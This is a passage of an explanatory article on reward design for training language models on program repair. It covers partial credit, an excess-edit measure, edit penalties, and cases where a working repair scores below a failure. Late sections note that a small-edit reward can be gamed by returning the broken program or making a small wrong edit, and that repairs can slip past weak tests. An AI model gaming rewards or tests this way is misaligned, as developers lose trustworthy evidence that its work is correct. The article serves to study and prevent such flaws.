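They saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow instructions with two requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and the other gave 1 only for meeting both. When the model already met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the model met both about equally often at the start, both rewards tended to work. In some cases with a large gap, however, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the starting probabilities are only a rough guide to which reward will work.

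The analysis may also explain why partial credit helped with the film quotation. A mediocre answer need not stop the model from learning the correct one if the model represents the two similarly, because making one more likely then makes the other more likely too. The model probably represents a quotation with one wrong word much like the exact quotation. Learning to start with a verb, however, doesn't help the model meet an unrelated requirement.

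In this analysis, a wrong reward does little harm if the model almost never writes the answer, or if the answer is bad and its reward is still below average. But whether an answer's reward is above average changes during training. For example, the correct line `if not age < 18:` earns 0.76 for similarity. Training makes this line more likely while the model's attempts average 0.5, but less likely once they average 0.85, even though the line is still correct.

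### Measuring unnecessary edits

An edit penalty addresses repairs that work but change too much. To measure the excess, Zhu and colleagues needed programs with a known smallest fix, so they planted bugs in correct programs, as in the Precise Debugging Benchmark. They took 400 Python tasks from BigCodeBench and made one or two small changes to each solution, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or reversing a sort. They kept a changed program only if it failed its tests. The functions averaged about ten lines, and half needed only one token changed.

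Their main measure is

excess distance = d(model's repair, broken program) − d(original program, broken program)

where d is the edit distance in tokens divided by the length of the longer program. They ignore comments and formatting. If a 100-token function needs one token changed and the model changes 21, the excess is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20.

Zhu and colleagues give an example of a bug that takes a one-line fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that no test required. The researchers also had GPT-5.5 label 530 working repairs that changed much more code than necessary. About 64% added checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task again in a different way. About 35% changed what the program returned or its effects on other data, although models agreed only moderately on this last label. Changing a program's results or effects can break other software even when the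 tests pass.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether people care about the excess. Three programmers with five to ten years' experience compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model wrote them. For each pair, they chose which repair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original. Excluding ties, the majority chose the repair with less excess 94.8% of the time for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. The ease-of-review result is more informative, because faithfulness to the original is close to what the measure counts. It is also better evidence than the PAFT study, whose annotators were told to prefer small patches.

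A large excess doesn't always mean over-editing. One annotator inspected 100 working repairs with a large excess and found unnecessary edits in 79. Another 17 were valid fixes that took a different approach, and four were unclear. A penalty based on this measure would therefore also apply to some repairs with no unnecessary edits.

### Limiting edits without training

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to keep its changes small. Zhu and colleagues compared a plain request to fix the function with one that added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the added instruction lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of programs that passed by 2.3 percentage points. The excess for GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort fell from 0.299 to 0.159. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was already low, and fell from 0.070 to 0.056.

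Asking a model for small fixes can also make it repair fewer programs correctly. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, asking GPT-4 for minimal changes lowered its pass rate on programs in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, from 69.5% to 56.0%. However, the share of programs it repaired with no more line edits than the reference fix rose from 2.3% to 22.1%. GPT-4 is an old model, so developers should test the instruction on the model and language they use.

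Another option is to charge for edits while the model writes. For correcting Chinese text, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Training-free LLM-based Approach to General Chinese Character Error Correction*, choose the sentence with the highest value of

log probability as a correction + log probability as ordinary text − weighted edit distance

The edit penalty is 3.75 for replacing a character with one that sounds the same, 8.5 for inserting a character and 9 for deleting one. Ignoring some smaller adjustments, a same-sound replacement is worth making only if it makes the product of the two probabilities about 40 times larger. These penalties reflect which typing mistakes are common, not which are harmful. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.0 out of 100 on the new test, compared with 29.0 when Zhou and colleagues only showed it examples. The method changes more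 than the edit penalty, so not all of the gain can be attributed to it.

### Training a model to make smaller repairs

To see whether a model could learn the habit, Zhu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on 4,141 programs with between one and ten planted bugs each. They compared four methods:

- Imitation: the model learns to write the known repair.
- Selective imitation: the model writes eight repairs, and learns from the three working ones with the fewest edits.
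- Preference: the model learns to prefer its working repair with the fewest edits to the one with the most.
- Reinforcement learning: the model writes 16 repairs, and a reward based on the tests and the edits scores each one.

They then tested each version on the kinds of bugs it had trained on and on 20 new kinds. The last column shows the change on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test on which the original model scored 32.6%.

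| Method | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | General programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Selective imitation | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Preference | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Imitation has the lowest excess on new bugs, but it repaired fewer than half of the programs, and its average covers only the programs it repaired. Suppose one model repairs the 40 easiest programs out of 100 with one edit each. A second model does the same and also repairs 40 harder ones with five edits each. The averages are 1 and 3, so the first model looks more precise, although the second did at least as well on every program. A fairer comparison uses only the programs that both models repaired, or counts the share of all programs that each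 model repaired with few edits.

The negative excess means that some repairs were smaller than the supposedly smallest fix. For imitation, this happened in 21.3% of the correct repairs on new bugs. Reversing the planted changes always restores the original program, but a smaller edit may pass the tests, for instance if no test detects one of the changes.

### When a correct repair earns less than a failure

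The reward that Zhu and colleagues used for reinforcement learning was

reward for a working repair = 0.1 − excess distance

and −0.2 for a repair that failed. A working repair with no excess earns 0.1. With an excess of 0.30 it earns −0.2, the same as a failure, and with an excess of 0.35 it earns −0.25, which is less. This threshold isn't far-fetched. GPT-5.5's working repairs in the 400-task test had an average excess of about 0.30 under the plain request, so on average they would have earned no more than failures.

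Training compares each attempt with the others on the same program. If 15 attempts fail and one works with an excess of 0.35, the average reward is about −0.203. The working repair scores below that average and the failures score slightly above it, so training makes the working repair less likely.

Each program in this dataset is a correct one with a few planted changes, so a small correct repair always exists, and the model can usually produce better attempts to learn from than a large rewrite. For a real bug that needs a redesign, a large repair may be the only working one the model ever writes. If the known fix is just as large, subtracting its size from the size of the repair avoids penalizing the model, but real projects often have no known smallest fix.

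Subtracting the size of the smallest fix adds the same amount to the reward of every working repair of a program, so their order doesn't change. It changes only how they compare with failures.

Zhu and colleagues also trained the model with each part of the reward alone. The table gives the results on new kinds of bugs.

| Reward | Passed | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
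| Edits only | 77.5% | 0.070 |
| Both | 78.2% | 0.050 |

Rewarding small edits alone led to more working programs than rewarding correctness alone. Zhu and colleagues attribute this largely to the dataset, in which the correct solution is also the one with minimal edits. A model that already tries to fix the bug and learns to leave everything else alone will often produce the right program. But a small wrong edit can earn the same reward as a small correct one, and returning the broken program takes no edits. On bugs that need long repairs, rewarding small edits could favour attempts that don't work.

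Training mostly made the model's edits smaller and had little effect on how many bugs it could fix. In a separate run with one bug per program, reinforcement learning cut the excess from 0.089 to 0.024, while the pass rate went from 74.5% to 75.3%. The smaller edits carried over to real Java bugs from Defects4J, where the model's average patch shrank from 51.9 token edits to 35.3. The pass rate there was 7.4% before training and 7.0% after, so these averages come from few repairs.

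### Keeping correct repairs ahead of failures

*QiMeng-PRepair* first trained models on correctness alone and found that their repairs grew as training went on. The number of line edits eventually exceeded 60% of the number of lines in the broken program. Its alternative, which needs no known fix, compares the model's working repairs with each other:

reward for a working repair = 1 − β × P

P is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when a repair has more edits than the other working repairs of the same program. A failed repair earns 0. The penalty applies only if enough of the attempts on that program work. In the best Python setting, the threshold was 80% and β was 0.05, so every working repair earned at least 0.95. A penalty this small can still have a large effect. If all the attempts work, they earn the same reward for correctness, so only the penalty affects which attempts become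 more likely.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A repair counts as minimal if it works and has no more line edits than the reference fix.

| Training | Verilog, passed | Verilog, minimal | Python, passed | Python, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 36.7% | 86.3% | 60.7% |
| Correctness only | 68.4% | 8.5% | 89.8% | 47.4% |
| Correctness and edits | 68.7% | 68.1% | 91.2% | 81.6% |

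Training on correctness alone and training on both correctness and small fixes led to similar Verilog pass rates, but about one in eight working repairs was minimal after the first, compared with almost all after the second. The minimal share is calculated over all programs, so a model can't raise it by failing on the hard ones. The Verilog results may overstate the method's benefit, because the training and test programs came from the same collection and models planted the bugs in both. In the Python test, where people had planted the bugs, the gain was smaller but still large.

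On Python, the smaller 3B model did worse when trained with the edit-aware reward than when trained on correctness only. Its pass rate with one attempt was 79.1%, down from 80.5%, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts passed was 81.1%, down from 88.4%. The model's attempts may have become more alike, which would matter to a developer who plans to generate many patches and test them all.

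The threshold seems to have mattered little. With the same β but no threshold, the 7B model passed 90.7% of the Python tests and made minimal repairs to 81.7% of the programs, almost the same as with the threshold. A penalty five times as strong lowered these figures to 88.8% and 77.9%. The results support keeping the penalty light more clearly than they support delaying it until most attempts work.

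### Choosing the reward

When software can be run, the tests should be the main part of the reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, reaches the same conclusion. It recommends using similarity to a known solution only as a supplement, or when there is nothing to run. Wei and colleagues' results show that similarity can be useful when there is nothing to run.

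Before adding partial credit, a developer should sample a few thousand answers from the untrained model. If a few percent are fully correct, an all-or-nothing reward may be enough, as it was for Qwen2-7B. If correct answers are much rarer, partial credit is worth trying, but the developer should track the share of fully correct answers separately from the reward. Switching to an all-or-nothing reward once the model succeeds regularly would make sense, though none of these studies tested this.

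An edit penalty should never make a working repair score lower than a failed one. *QiMeng-PRepair* ensures this by keeping β small. Zhu and colleagues' reward could do the same by capping the deduction. With a cap of 0.25, the worst working repair would earn −0.15, still above the −0.2 for a failure. *BoostAPR* (2026) also caps its penalty for large edits, but applies it to failed patches too, so a failed patch with few edits scores slightly higher than one with many. No study here compares capped and uncapped penalties on bugs that need large repairs, where the difference should matter most.

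A developer who penalises edits to leaflets, letters or medical notes can't run tests on them, so the reward needs another check of correctness, such as a list of required facts. Without one, a model that leaves the incorrect "50 mg" in the leaflet gets the highest possible reward because it makes no edits.
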